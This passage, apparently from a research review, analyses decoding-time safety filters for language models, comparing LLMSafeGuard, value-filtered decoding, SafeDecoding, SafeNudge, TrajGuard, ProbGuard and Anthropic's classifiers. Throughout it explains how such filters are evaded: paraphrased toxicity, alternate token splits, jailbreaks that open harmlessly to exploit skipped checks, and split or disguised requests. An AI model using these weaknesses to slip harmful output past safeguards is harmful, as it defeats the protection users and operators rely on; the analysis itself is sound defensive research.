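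A similarity filter would catch most of these copies, since a spelling mistake barely moves an embedding. The error rates from MemFree therefore don't carry over. The mechanism probably does, because it depends only on the model having likely alternatives just outside the region that the filter rejects. (MemFree's tests used greedy decoding. Beam search, which compares whole continuations, might find such alternatives more reliably.)

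Looser matching catches more copies but still misses some. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* counted a text as a near copy if it differed from the original by at most five token edits. Some obvious copies still exceeded that limit because their punctuation and formatting differed. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested MemFree with sequences of 6, 12 and 24 tokens. Matching shorter sequences blocked more, but near-duplicates got through at every length.

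Later work looked at copies that keep the story but change the words. In the *CopyBench* (2024) tests, MemFree reduced literal copying to zero but left the copying of events and characters about the same. *CopyShield* (2026) found the same pattern in a model trained to avoid verbatim copying, which still produced non-literal copies in 11 of 200 cases, compared with 10 of 200 for the model without that training.

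To test LLMSafeGuard, their similarity filter, on copyrighted text, Dong and colleagues used paragraphs from popular books as the demonstration examples and asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to continue passages from those books. The filter reduced the average longest common subsequence, a measure of wording shared with the original, from 11.09 tokens to 4.03. In one published example, the unfiltered continuation of a scene from *Harry Potter* shared 48 tokens with the original. The filtered version shared six, but it still explained the school's sorting ceremony and what a house means to its pupils.

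If beam search paraphrases the rejected text, that may be enough for copyright, since the law mainly protects the wording, but toxic text and dangerous instructions do as much harm in new words. Both cases would score equally well on a measure of shared wording.

### Searching for text that a classifier accepts

ToxiGen, a dataset of implied toxicity, provides more direct evidence about toxic text. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated part of it with a beam search that combined the language model's probabilities with scores from a classifier, HateBERT. Starting from toxic prompts, the search favoured text that HateBERT rated harmless. A safety system that uses a classifier to guide generation has the same objective, although the researchers wanted to find the classifier's mistakes.

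Adding the HateBERT classifier to the beam search made the output less toxic on average, but HateBERT also misjudged more of it. A comparison used each of 125 prompts once with the classifier in the search and once without. With the classifier, the average toxicity rating that people gave to texts from toxic prompts fell from 3.75 to 2.97 on a five-point scale, while the share of all texts that HateBERT misjudged rose from 16.8% to 26.4%.

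The second effect was stronger in a larger sample of about 9,000 statements. Of the statements that people rated toxic, HateBERT misjudged 59% of those written with the classifier in the search and 27% of those written without it. The search did not make the output less toxic in this sample. When the prompts were toxic, 67% of the texts were toxic with the search and 58% without it. The two methods did not use the same prompts here, so the smaller experiment is better evidence on whether the search reduces toxicity.

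A similarity filter should have a weaker version of this effect. ToxiGen's search favored candidates more the better the classifier scored them, while a filter with a threshold only rejects candidates and treats all those that pass equally. But every surviving text has passed the filter, so an operator who uses the same filter to measure the remaining toxicity will find none.

### Translation, where a good alternative usually exists

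Filtering beam search works well in translation. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2024) describes MinTox, a method for fixing translations that contain a toxic word when the original has none. The system first translates normally and checks the result against a list of toxic words. If it finds one, it checks the original sentence too. It repeats the beam search with that word banned only if the original is clean.

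MinTox cut the share of sentences with added toxicity from 0.59% to 0.03% on one standard test set, averaged over translations from English into more than 140 languages. BLEU, the usual measure of agreement with a human translation, dropped slightly, from 17.96 to 17.29. Results were weaker for speech output, where later stages of the system, which the filter didn't control, could bring toxic words back.

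Filtering translations is easier than filtering a chat model's output in two ways. First, the original sentence shows whether a toxic word belongs in the translation, so the filter can leave a faithful translation of an insult alone. Second, a clean sentence has a clean translation, which a competent model probably ranks near the top, so the filter only has to remove a mistake. After a jailbreak prompt, the model itself ranks the harmful text highly, and there may be no harmless answer close behind it.

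A native speaker checked the Catalan translations that had contained a toxic word and found 21 still toxic after MinTox's filtering, down from 231. Eighteen of the 21 contained *porqueria* ("crap"). In 17 of these, MinTox had banned one way of dividing the word into tokens, and the model produced it through a different division. In the other, MinTox had banned a stronger swearword and the model used *porqueria* instead. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest banning every possible division, which would fix the first problem. Banning the whole list of toxic words at once would address the second, but it would lower translation quality slightly more.

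### When nothing acceptable remains

When the filter rejects candidates, LLMSafeGuard is designed to check replacements until it has enough to continue writing. Each step requires twice as many acceptable candidates as the beam width, or 40 for the beam of 20 that Dong and colleagues used in their toxicity test. When they had the filter check every step, writing 50 tokens took an average of 187 rounds of checking, or nearly four per step.

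Most of the rejections came early. The filter rejected 42% of candidates at the first step and 5% after 25 steps. This suggests that once the beam has moved away from the stored insults, it tends to stay away. The sentence openings in that test still left the model plenty of acceptable continuations.

If every candidate fails, LLMSafeGuard rolls back to the last step it checked and tries again. In the toxicity test with the standard settings, it did so an average of only 0.16 times per text. The published pseudocode does not show what makes the second attempt different, but the filter normally skips some steps, so presumably it checks those on the second attempt.

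Rolling back helps only if an acceptable path exists. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, LLMSafeGuard searched endlessly and produced no output. A prompt that pushed nearly all candidates close to the stored examples could probably cause the same failure at the normal threshold of 0.3. The system would output no harmful text, but the operator would keep paying for the endless search. A real system would therefore need a limit on the number of attempts and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

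Safe Beam Search always keeps some candidates, so it never runs out of them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with a special marker inserted at random places in harmful passages. The model learned to give the marker a higher probability when a text was becoming harmful. During decoding, Safe Beam Search computes the probability that the marker would be the next token after each candidate. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest marker probabilities, then keeps the K most probable texts from the other half.

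The rule ranks candidates by risk but has no fixed safety threshold. If four candidates have marker probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the decoder discards the first two and continues with the others, although all four are probably harmful. If the probabilities are 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, it also discards the first two, even if one of them was the best answer. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would reject all four in the first case and none in the second.

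Filtering at every step can still make the text much safer if the candidates include safer continuations. If the model was trained to refuse, one of those continuations may be a refusal.

Maini and colleagues report large improvements from their combined methods. Before any training to follow instructions, a model with standard pretraining completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Training on refusals then brought the attack success rate of every version close to zero, but further training on school mathematics, which contained no harmful content, raised the standard model's rate to 38.8%. The rate rose only to 20.0% with changes to the pretraining data alone, which included examples of refusals and explanations of why some requests are harmful, and to about 8% when the marker was also added to pretraining.

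Little of this can be credited to the decoder. Maini and colleagues plot the effect of Safe Beam Search separately but give no figure for it in the text, and the base model was already much safer without it. The benchmarks consisted of plainly harmful requests, so "attack success" here mostly means that the model complied when asked, not that a jailbreak prompt overcame its defences.

Instead of sampling again, the system could refuse as soon as the filter rejects one text. In the invented example at the start of this section, the adversarial prompt would then yield toxic text in 11.7% of attempts, down from 86%, because most attempts would end in a refusal. The ordinary prompt would get a refusal 14% of the time, and about a third of those refusals would replace a harmless answer. The filter's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what the system does after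 a rejection.

One of the defences in *CopyShield* almost eliminated non-literal copying, but it did so by blocking 168 of 200 requests before the model wrote anything. One of the remaining 32 answers was a copy, and 32 answers are too few to tell whether the defence made the answers themselves any safer. The defence also refused 16% of ordinary questions. Ippolito and colleagues point out that the alternative, rerunning the model until it writes something else, may never produce an answer if the model assigns a high enough probability to a forbidden text.

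A compromise is to use the share of rejected texts as a warning sign. The filter in the example rejects 14% of what the model writes after the ordinary prompt and 86% after the adversarial one. A system that drew ten independent texts and refused whenever the filter rejected more than half would refuse the adversarial prompt over 99% of the time and the ordinary one about once in a thousand. LLMSafeGuard already calculates this share for its rollback rule, so the change would be small. Real prompts would be harder to separate, because candidates in a beam resemble one another and because Dong and colleagues' sentence openings had a 42% rejection rate at the first step. Value-filtered decoding, which rejects partial texts that are unlikely to end safely, could use a similar rule.

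The warning sign disappears if most of the harmful text is paraphrased. Swapping the two toxic shares in the adversarial case makes 90% of the output paraphrased toxicity and 8% toxic text that resembles the examples. The filter then rejects only about 17% of the texts, hardly more than after the ordinary prompt, and 98% of what it accepts is toxic.

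## Can a filter judge text that is not yet finished?

A filter inside beam search has to judge fragments, which can seem more or less harmful than the finished text. "I could kill" may turn into a threat or into "I could kill for a cup of tea". An answer that opens with a warning about the law may go on to explain how to break it. LLMSafeGuard compares each fragment with complete toxic comments, which measures how closely the text so far resembles them. To predict how the text will end, a filter also needs information about the prompt and the model that will write the rest.

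Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, give an example in which two answers part at a single word. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, how to open all the fire hydrants in a town. The answer began by warning that tampering with hydrants is illegal in most places "without". The unfiltered model continued with "permission" and then gave a step-by-step guide. With the researchers' filter, the next word was "authorization", and the answer advised against trying. An encoder would give the two fragments almost the same embedding, so a similarity filter would almost certainly accept both or reject both. (One pair of answers doesn't prove that the word made the difference, because the model samples the rest of the answer at random.)

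*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that detectors trained on complete responses also do worse on incomplete ones, and that they tend to stop harmful output late because they become more accurate as the response grows. It proposes a detector trained on 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for individual tokens. *PlugGuard* describes a detector that uses the model's internal states to track how risk changes during a response.

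*SentGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks text after each sentence instead of after each token. Stopping unsafe responses this way shortened them by an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the benchmark. Much of an unsafe response can therefore come after the point where a detector could recognise it as unsafe.

The operator of a similarity filter could imitate this training by storing the beginnings of toxic comments as extra examples. But many toxic comments begin harmlessly, so the filter would reject a lot of harmless text.

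### When LLMSafeGuard checks

LLMSafeGuard does not check every token. After a check, it uses this rule to choose the step for the next one:

$$\text{next check} = \text{current step} + \left\lceil 2^{\lambda(\tau - s)} \right\rceil$$

Here *τ* is the rejection threshold of 0.3, *s* is the similarity between the candidates and the demonstration examples, and the brackets mean rounding up. The constant *λ*, which Dong and colleagues set to 200, controls how quickly the gap grows as similarity falls.

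| Similarity *s* | Gap with λ = 100 | Gap with λ = 200 | Gap with λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.295 | 2 steps | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.28 | 4 steps | 16 steps | 1,024 steps |
| 0.27 | 8 steps | 64 steps | 32,768 steps |

With the standard setting, a similarity of 0.27 is enough to postpone the next check by 64 steps. The texts in the toxicity test were only 50 tokens long, so a candidate slightly below the threshold could go unchecked until the end.

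The printed formula also has a problem with how it computes *s*, which it takes as the minimum similarity across many candidates and many examples. If this means the lowest score among the candidates, each measured against its nearest example, the least suspicious candidate sets the gap for all of them. One harmless candidate at 0.27 would postpone the check by 64 steps even if every other candidate were at 0.299.

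If the minimum is also taken over all the examples, the rule would allow almost no checks. Any large collection contains some comment unrelated to the candidate, with a similarity near zero, and a similarity of zero gives a gap of about a quintillion steps. Yet Dong and colleagues report checking an average of 19.4 steps per 50-token text.

That figure is close to the maximum the rule allows. Every candidate that passes a check has a similarity below 0.3, so the gap between checks is always at least two steps, and a 50-token text gets at most 25 checks unless the system rolls back. To reach 19.4, the similarity in the formula must usually have been above 0.29. This would make sense if the software used the surviving candidate with the highest similarity, since at least one of 40 survivors is often close to the threshold. The printed formula therefore probably differs slightly from the one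 that produced the results.

Both versions are vulnerable to text that opens harmlessly. If a jailbreak prompt leads the model to begin with a long, polite introduction, all the candidates will be far from the stored insults, so the next check may be dozens of tokens away, and the model could write the harmful part before then. This is an inference from the formula, and Dong and colleagues did not test such an attack. Their published algorithm also returns the finished text without a final check. An operator could add one and limit the gap between checks to a few steps.

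### What the skipped checks cost

Dong and colleagues compared their rule with three fixed schedules on the toxicity test. Without a filter, the average toxicity score was 0.788. A "round" in this table is one call to the validator, the component that accepts or rejects candidates.

| Schedule | Toxicity score | Steps checked | Rounds of checking | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.106 | 50 | 187.0 | 0.722 |
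| LLMSafeGuard's rule | 0.124 | 19.4 | 145.4 | 0.510 |
| Every five steps | 0.132 | 11.9 | 168.7 | 0.520 |
| Doubling intervals (steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …) | 0.163 | 8.5 | 159.4 | 0.505 |

The rule cut the time by 29% compared with checking every step, and toxicity rose only slightly. Its advantage over checking every five steps is small and may be due to chance. Dong and colleagues averaged five runs but did not report how much the runs differed.

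Skipping steps saved less work than expected. Checking every step took fewer than four rounds per checked step, while checking every five steps took about 14 rounds per checked step. This is probably because an unchecked beam drifts towards toxic text, so more candidates fail at the next check and the decoder has to find more replacements.

For the same reason, a larger *λ* weakens the filter without making it much faster. As *λ* rose from 100 to 500, the toxicity score increased from 0.117 to 0.169, but the time per text stayed between 0.51 and 0.54 seconds. In the copyright test, raising *λ* from 200 to 500 increased the average overlap with the original book from 4.03 to 7.32 tokens and reduced the time by only about a tenth.

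The rule relies on the fall in rejected candidates described earlier, from 42% at the first step to 5% after 25 steps. Early filtering may have steered the text away from the stored insults. But the embedding of a longer text reflects more subjects, so a single insult changes it less, and the rejection rate may have fallen partly because the filter became less able to detect insults.

The pattern may also be particular to this test, because its sentence openings made the risk greatest at the first word. A response to a jailbreak prompt may instead start harmlessly and contain most of the harm later. A rule that checks less often once the text looks safe would then make fewer checks just when the harm appears.

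### The probability of a safe ending

The value function addresses the problem with fragments directly. It gives the probability that a partial text will end as a safe response if the model continues it. For a prompt *x* and the first *t* tokens of a response, Einbinder and colleagues define it as

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \Pr\left(r = 1 \mid x, y_{1:t}\right),$$

where *r* is 1 if the finished response is safe and 0 if it isn't. One could estimate this by letting the model finish the text a hundred times and counting the safe endings.

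In this invented example, a similarity filter rejects fragments at or above 0.3 and a value filter rejects those below 0.2.

| Prompt | Fragment | Similarity | Value | Similarity filter | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about breakfast | "I could kill" | 0.45 | 0.95 | rejects | accepts |
| A request for a recipe | "Of course. First," | 0.05 | 0.99 | accepts | accepts |
| A request for help with a crime | "Of course. First," | 0.05 | 0.10 | accepts | rejects |

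The last two rows contain the same words, so a filter that compares only the output with its examples can't distinguish them. Their values differ because the prompt affects what the model will write next. The value also depends on the model, and would be higher for one that usually recovers and refuses after the same three words.

Finishing every fragment a hundred times would be far too slow, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the value from the model's internal state at each token. They sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and had another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judge whether each finished response was safe. They then gave every token the label of its whole response. An opening that sometimes led to a safe response and sometimes to an unsafe one appeared with both labels, so the network learned to give it a probability between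 the two.

Unlike a similarity filter, this method requires training. The network also works only with the model it was trained on, and it needs access to that model's internal state.

### Filtering by value

Value-filtered decoding samples one token at a time and accepts only tokens whose value is at least a threshold *c*. This produces the filtered distribution from the previous section, but for each token instead of for whole texts. Einbinder and colleagues prove that it stays as close as possible to the model's distribution while excluding every token below the threshold. (They measure closeness by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.)

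They also prove that filtering with the exact value function never makes the model less safe on average. The proof uses the definition of a fragment's value as the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose a fragment has a value of 0.6 and two equally likely next tokens, with values of 0.9 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.4, the filter removes the second token, and the probability of a safe ending rises from 0.6 to at least 0.9.

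If the current fragment has a value of at least *c*, at least one next token must too, because the fragment's value is the average of the values of its possible next tokens. After an acceptable first token, the filter can therefore always find another acceptable token. A finished response has a value of either 0 or 1, so with exact values and any threshold above zero, the filter would accept the last token only if the response was safe. Real systems can only estimate these values, and any unsafe text that gets through is due to errors in the estimates.

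All of this assumes that some acceptable token exists. With exact values, that can fail only at the first token, if a prompt makes every opening likely to end badly, but with estimated values it can fail at any step. Einbinder and colleagues call the assumption mild when the threshold isn't too high, which is reasonable for ordinary prompts but less certain for a jailbreak prompt.

In practice, the system draws one token and, if the filter rejects it, draws up to 39 more and uses the first acceptable one. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest estimated value. This fallback prevents the endless search that LLMSafeGuard can run into, but it also means the system may continue an unsafe response after the filter has rejected every candidate. If the acceptable openings, such as the first words of a refusal, have a combined probability of 5%, 40 draws will include at least one about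 87% of the time. If their combined probability is 1%, the chance falls to 33%.

### A limit on needless changes

A filter that rejects fragments will sometimes interfere with a response that would have ended safely anyway. Einbinder and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often this happens:

$$\Pr(V_t < c \text{ at some } t \mid \text{safe ending}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\,\middle|\,\text{safe ending}\right],$$

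where *p* is the probability that the unfiltered model responds safely to a given prompt. Take *c* = 0.2, so that the first factor is 0.25. If every prompt ends safely 90% of the time, the second factor is 0.1/0.9 and the limit is about 0.03. At most 3% of the safe responses would trigger the filter.

The proof uses the odds against a safe ending, which start at 1 to 9. If the value drops to 0.2, the odds become 4 to 1, which is 36 times higher. Among responses that do end safely, the ratio of the current odds to the starting odds behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 36 is at most 1 in 36, or about 0.03.

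If every prompt ends safely only 10% of the time, the second factor is 0.9/0.1 and the limit is 2.25, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. When every prompt has the same *p*, the formula is informative only if *p* is greater than *c*.

An operator may not mind needless changes after a jailbreak prompt, but such changes could hurt people with legitimate questions that the model often answers unsafely, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses. The average over all prompts can hide this problem. If 99% of prompts end safely 90% of the time and 1% end safely 10% of the time, the overall limit is still about 0.03. More importantly, the formula limits only the changes to safe responses, not the number of unsafe ones that get through.

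The proof also requires exact values. For estimated values, Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control to set the threshold. They collect responses known to be safe, record the lowest estimated value in each, and choose the highest threshold that would have interfered with only a small share of them. With 99 safe responses and a target of 5%, the filter could interfere with at most four of them. The guarantee holds for any estimator, but a poor one leads to a lower threshold and therefore a weaker filter.

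This guarantee depends on new prompts coming from the same source as the collected ones. Someone who writes prompts to defeat the filter breaks that condition.

### How well it worked

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three small open models with questions from the safety research datasets HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. Many of the questions are openly harmful, but the researchers did not use jailbreak prompts designed to get past a safeguard. On HH-RLHF, 84% of the unfiltered responses were harmless. The table shows the results with up to 40 draws per token.

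| Target rate of needless changes | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to unfiltered response | Used the fallback | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% | 44.7 |

At the most cautious setting, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. It reduced the share of harmful responses from 16% to 6.5% only when it was allowed to change up to 45% of the safe ones. These changes matter less than the figure suggests, because a changed response is usually still an answer. The three reweighting methods in the comparison changed every response.

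The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge was told to count any refusal as unhelpful and compliance with a criminal request as helpful. Some of the fall is therefore what a safety filter is supposed to achieve.

The same judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supplied both the training labels and the safety scores. If it consistently mislabels some kind of response, the value network may have learned the mistake and the test would not reveal it. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of the 280 responses they checked (91.4%).

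### Early accuracy and costly errors

On HH-RLHF, the value network was almost as accurate early in a response as at the end. Einbinder and colleagues report an AUC of 0.952 for the first quarter of the response and 0.962 for the last; chance would give 0.5. With a score cutoff of 0.5, the network identified about 70% of unsafe responses from their first quarter. On BeaverTails, it identified 53% from the first quarter and at most 71% from any later quarter.

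This seems to show that a filter can judge unfinished text, at least for ordinary prompts. But the model's internal state also contains information about the prompt, and many of these prompts were openly harmful, so the network may have recognised a dangerous question as much as a dangerous answer. Jailbreaks that disguise their purpose would remove some of that information, so early accuracy could be lower on them.

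Its probabilities were also less reliable than its rankings. On average, they differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the part of the response. So a fragment that passes a threshold of 0.2 on the estimated value may have less than a 20% chance of ending safely.

A threshold filter can tolerate some of this error, because an error changes its decision only if it moves a token's estimated value across the threshold. Reweighting uses the estimates to change every probability, so every error matters. Suppose each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.1. If a method reweights tokens by *e*^(10*V*), the strongest setting of one baseline, the errors can shift up to 46% of the probability to the wrong tokens. A threshold filter would make no mistakes if no token's true value were within 0.1 of the threshold, but it could do worse than reweighting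 if most of the values were close to it.

Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the estimates, twice as large as their normal variation. On HH-RLHF, the share of harmless responses rose from 93.5% to 94.5%, which is within the margin of error. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it fell from 93.5% to 87.5%, still above the unfiltered model's 76%. Value-filtered decoding did better than the reweighting baseline in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, random noise raises some estimates and lowers others, whereas a jailbreak could make the network consistently overestimate safety.

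Some errors turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In three published examples, the unfiltered model began with a warning and then declined or discouraged the harmful act. The filter rejected a word in that response, and the replacement led to an answer that warned the user but still gave the information. This could not have happened if the filter's values had been exact. A similarity filter could make the same mistake if it rejected a refusal for naming the harmful subject.

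Without a trained network, a similarity filter could estimate how each unfinished candidate will end by having the model complete it several times and comparing the completed texts with the stored examples. With 40 candidates and ten 50-token continuations of each, a single check would require generating 20,000 tokens. The filter would also be estimating how likely a candidate is to end close to a stored example, not how likely it is to end unsafely, so paraphrased toxicity would still count as safe.

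## How well do decoding-time defences stop known jailbreak prompts?

In their developers' tests, the best decoding-time defences cut the average success rate of published jailbreak prompts from 46–83% to about 5% or less. These defences use trained models or the protected model's internal states rather than a comparison with demonstration examples, so the results show what filtering during decoding can achieve but not how well a similarity filter would work.

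*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the oldest of the four research systems compared here, changes the probabilities of an answer's first tokens to make a refusal more likely. SafeNudge, described in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025), adds a hidden instruction when an answer starts to look unsafe. The main system in *TrajGuard* tracks the model's internal states and stops the answer if they drift towards those typical of harmful requests. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the first ten steps of decoding to predict whether the answer will end up unsafe.

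| Defence | What it reads | When it intervenes | Tested on | Harmful answers, without → with | Cost to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities from the model and a safer copy | First two tokens | Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, six attacks | 83% → 4% and 10% → 1% | Quality score 1% and 5% lower |
| SafeNudge | Internal state at the latest token | Once, at any point | Llama-3.1-8B and an uncensored version, forced to begin by agreeing | 55% → 25% and 83% → 72% | About 5% worse at following instructions |
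| TrajGuard | Internal states in eight layers | Usually after 18 to 33 tokens | Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 12 attacks | 65% → 5% | 1.5 points more refusals of harmless but sensitive questions |
| ProbGuard | Prompt and token probabilities | After ten tokens | Qwen3-8B, six attacks | 46% → 0.75% | No figure for ordinary requests |

The percentages are averages over the attacks. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different models, attacks and judges. All the protected models are small and open, and several date from 2023.

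### Making a refusal more likely

Xu and colleagues noticed that refusal remains among the model's options even when a jailbreak succeeds. When they attacked Vicuna, an early chat model with weak safety training, "Sure" was by far the most probable first word, but words that begin a refusal still ranked near the top.

To take advantage of this, they made a second copy of the model and trained it to refuse. They started with 36 harmful questions, collected the model's own answers and kept only the refusals as training data. During decoding, SafeDecoding considers only tokens that rank highly in both copies and gives each one the score

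$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big),$$

where *p* is the original model's probability, *p′* is the safer copy's and *α* is 3. The decoder then rescales the scores to add up to one.

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "I", as in "I can't help with that", 0.10. The safer copy gives them 0.45 and 0.30. The new scores are 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15 for "Sure" and 0.10 + 3 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.70 for "I", so the refusal scores higher even though both copies gave "Sure" the higher probability.

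SafeDecoding applies its defence to only the first two tokens and then returns to normal decoding, so it adds only 3% to 7% to the time per token. But the model can still comply after those two tokens. In 31 of 250 responses, it first declined and then agreed.

The attack success rate may hide such cases. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the response contained a standard refusal phrase, which favours a defence that works by starting answers with one. But the improvement was not just an effect of counting phrases. They also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each response from 1 to 5, and on Vicuna the average for each of the six attacks fell from between 3.6 and 4.9 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

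A similarity filter can't raise a refusal in the ranking, and it wouldn't reject "Sure", which resembles no stored insult. A wide beam might keep a refusal among its candidates for a few steps, but more probable harmful candidates would push it out unless the filter started rejecting them almost immediately.

### Predicting the outcome from ten tokens

ProbGuard estimates the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe, which is one minus the value function that value-filtered decoding estimates. To produce training data, Huang and colleagues had models finish each partial answer 16 times and used a classifier to judge whether each completion was safe. If the classifier judged 12 of the 16 unsafe, the training target was 0.75.

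Unlike most guard models, ProbGuard takes the 50 most probable tokens at each step and averages their embeddings, weighted by probability. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.3, a text-only guard receives "Sure", while ProbGuard receives a mixture of the two. It needs the token probabilities but not the model's internal states, so one trained guard can work with several models.

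The tests used 100 harmful requests from each of two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with six attacks on each request. On AdvBench, 5 of the 600 attacks succeeded against ProbGuard and 22 against Llama Guard 3, which received the same ten tokens and was the best of the other guards overall. On HarmBench, 4 of the 600 succeeded against ProbGuard and 7 against Llama Guard 3. ProbGuard's lead is clear on AdvBench but could be due to chance on HarmBench.

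The token probabilities may explain only part of that lead. When Huang and colleagues trained the same guard on the chosen tokens alone, its estimates were almost as accurate as with the probabilities for two of the three models they tested. Training the guard to predict a probability instead of a yes or no may have mattered more.

Their main results don't include a false positive rate on ordinary requests. This is a serious gap because a guard that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. ProbGuard is unlikely to block everything, since its risk estimates are accurate, with a typical error of about 12 percentage points on one dataset. But the prompts in that test came from safety datasets, so the result is weak evidence of how ProbGuard handles everyday questions.

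Like a value filter, ProbGuard uses the prompt, so it can evaluate a harmless-looking opening that a similarity filter would have to accept.

### Following the model's internal states

TrajGuard is the closest of the four to a similarity filter, because its first stage also measures distance from stored examples. The researchers recorded the model's internal states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. During decoding, TrajGuard computes

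$$r = d_{\text{harmless}} - d_{\text{malicious}},$$

where each *d* is the distance between the model's current state and the centre of one group, adjusted for how much that group varies. A state at a distance of 9 from the harmless centre and 4 from the malicious one has a risk score of 5.

TrajGuard averages this score over eight layers and recent tokens. If the average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and has a language model judge whether the text so far is safe. In the main experiments, the protected model itself did this check. TrajGuard ends the answer if the text is judged unsafe and resets the score otherwise.

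TrajGuard needed the judge to avoid flagging many harmless prompts. Its false positive rate on these prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points without the judge, compared with 1.0 with it. Distance alone was a poor basis for blocking an answer, even with harmless examples for comparison and access to the model's internal states, neither of which a similarity filter has.

*TrajGuard* reports an average defence rate of 95%, which is the share of attacks that failed. Without any defence, 35% of the same attacks failed. The defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 65% to 5%, a reduction of about 92%.

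A good prompt filter did nearly as well. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that the researchers applied to the prompts alone, let 8% of attacks succeed on average and slightly beat TrajGuard on one of the four models. TrajGuard's larger advantage was in cost. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Qwen3Guard raised the false positive rate by 12.4 points and TrajGuard by 1.5. It also added 5 milliseconds per token rather than 43. (The comparison used Vicuna, which had a false positive rate of 37% on XSTest with no defence at all.)

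TrajGuard can act only after the model has written part of the answer. For most attacks, it stopped the model after 18 to 33 tokens, but for one that hides the request inside a fictional scenario, it took about 86. If the operator streams the answer to the user, the user will already have read those tokens.

### What happens after detection

SafeNudge shows that a defence can detect unsafe answers and still fail to prevent them. Its detector is a small neural network that scores the model's internal state after each token. The best version of the detector caught 97% of unsafe responses in new examples. With SafeNudge switched on, Llama Guard still classified 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmful requests as unsafe.

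The remedy probably explains the difference. When the score passes a threshold, SafeNudge inserts a sentence, hidden from the user, telling the model that it was about to write something unsafe and should correct itself. The model may not follow this instruction, and SafeNudge inserts it only once per answer. The uncensored version of Llama mostly didn't follow it, and 72% of its answers remained unsafe.

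SafeNudge and similarity filters in beam search both leave the model to write the replacement, so both depend on the model having a safe alternative. Ending the response as soon as SafeNudge detected a problem would have been safer.

Fonseca and colleagues also compared SafeNudge with their own version of FUDGE, an older reweighting method. FUDGE left 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe and raised perplexity from 5.4 to 20.2, while SafeNudge raised it only to 6.6. SafeNudge took less than half as long per token as FUDGE, but still about a third longer than the model with no defence.

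The preprint says that SafeNudge reduces unsafe responses by 30.4%, but this is the fall in percentage points from 55.4% to 25.0%, a relative reduction of 55%. The conference version, *SAFENUDGE* (2025), gives a range of 28.1% to 37.3%. The preprint's experiments simulated a successful attack by making the model begin its answer with an agreement. They used no jailbreak prompts, so the results don't show how SafeNudge performs against any particular type of jailbreak.

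### Classifiers built for commercial use

Anthropic has published the most extensive tests of classifiers that check output as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first system, which combined a prompt classifier with an output classifier, both trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this system refused 0.38% of real user traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

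They also found two kinds of attack that got past it. One split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. The other had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. A classifier that sees only the output can't reliably catch such an answer. Neither can a similarity filter, which also ignores the prompt, though that seemed to be an advantage earlier.

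Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and the answer together while the model is still writing. To test it, the company paid people to look for one jailbreak strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

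| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

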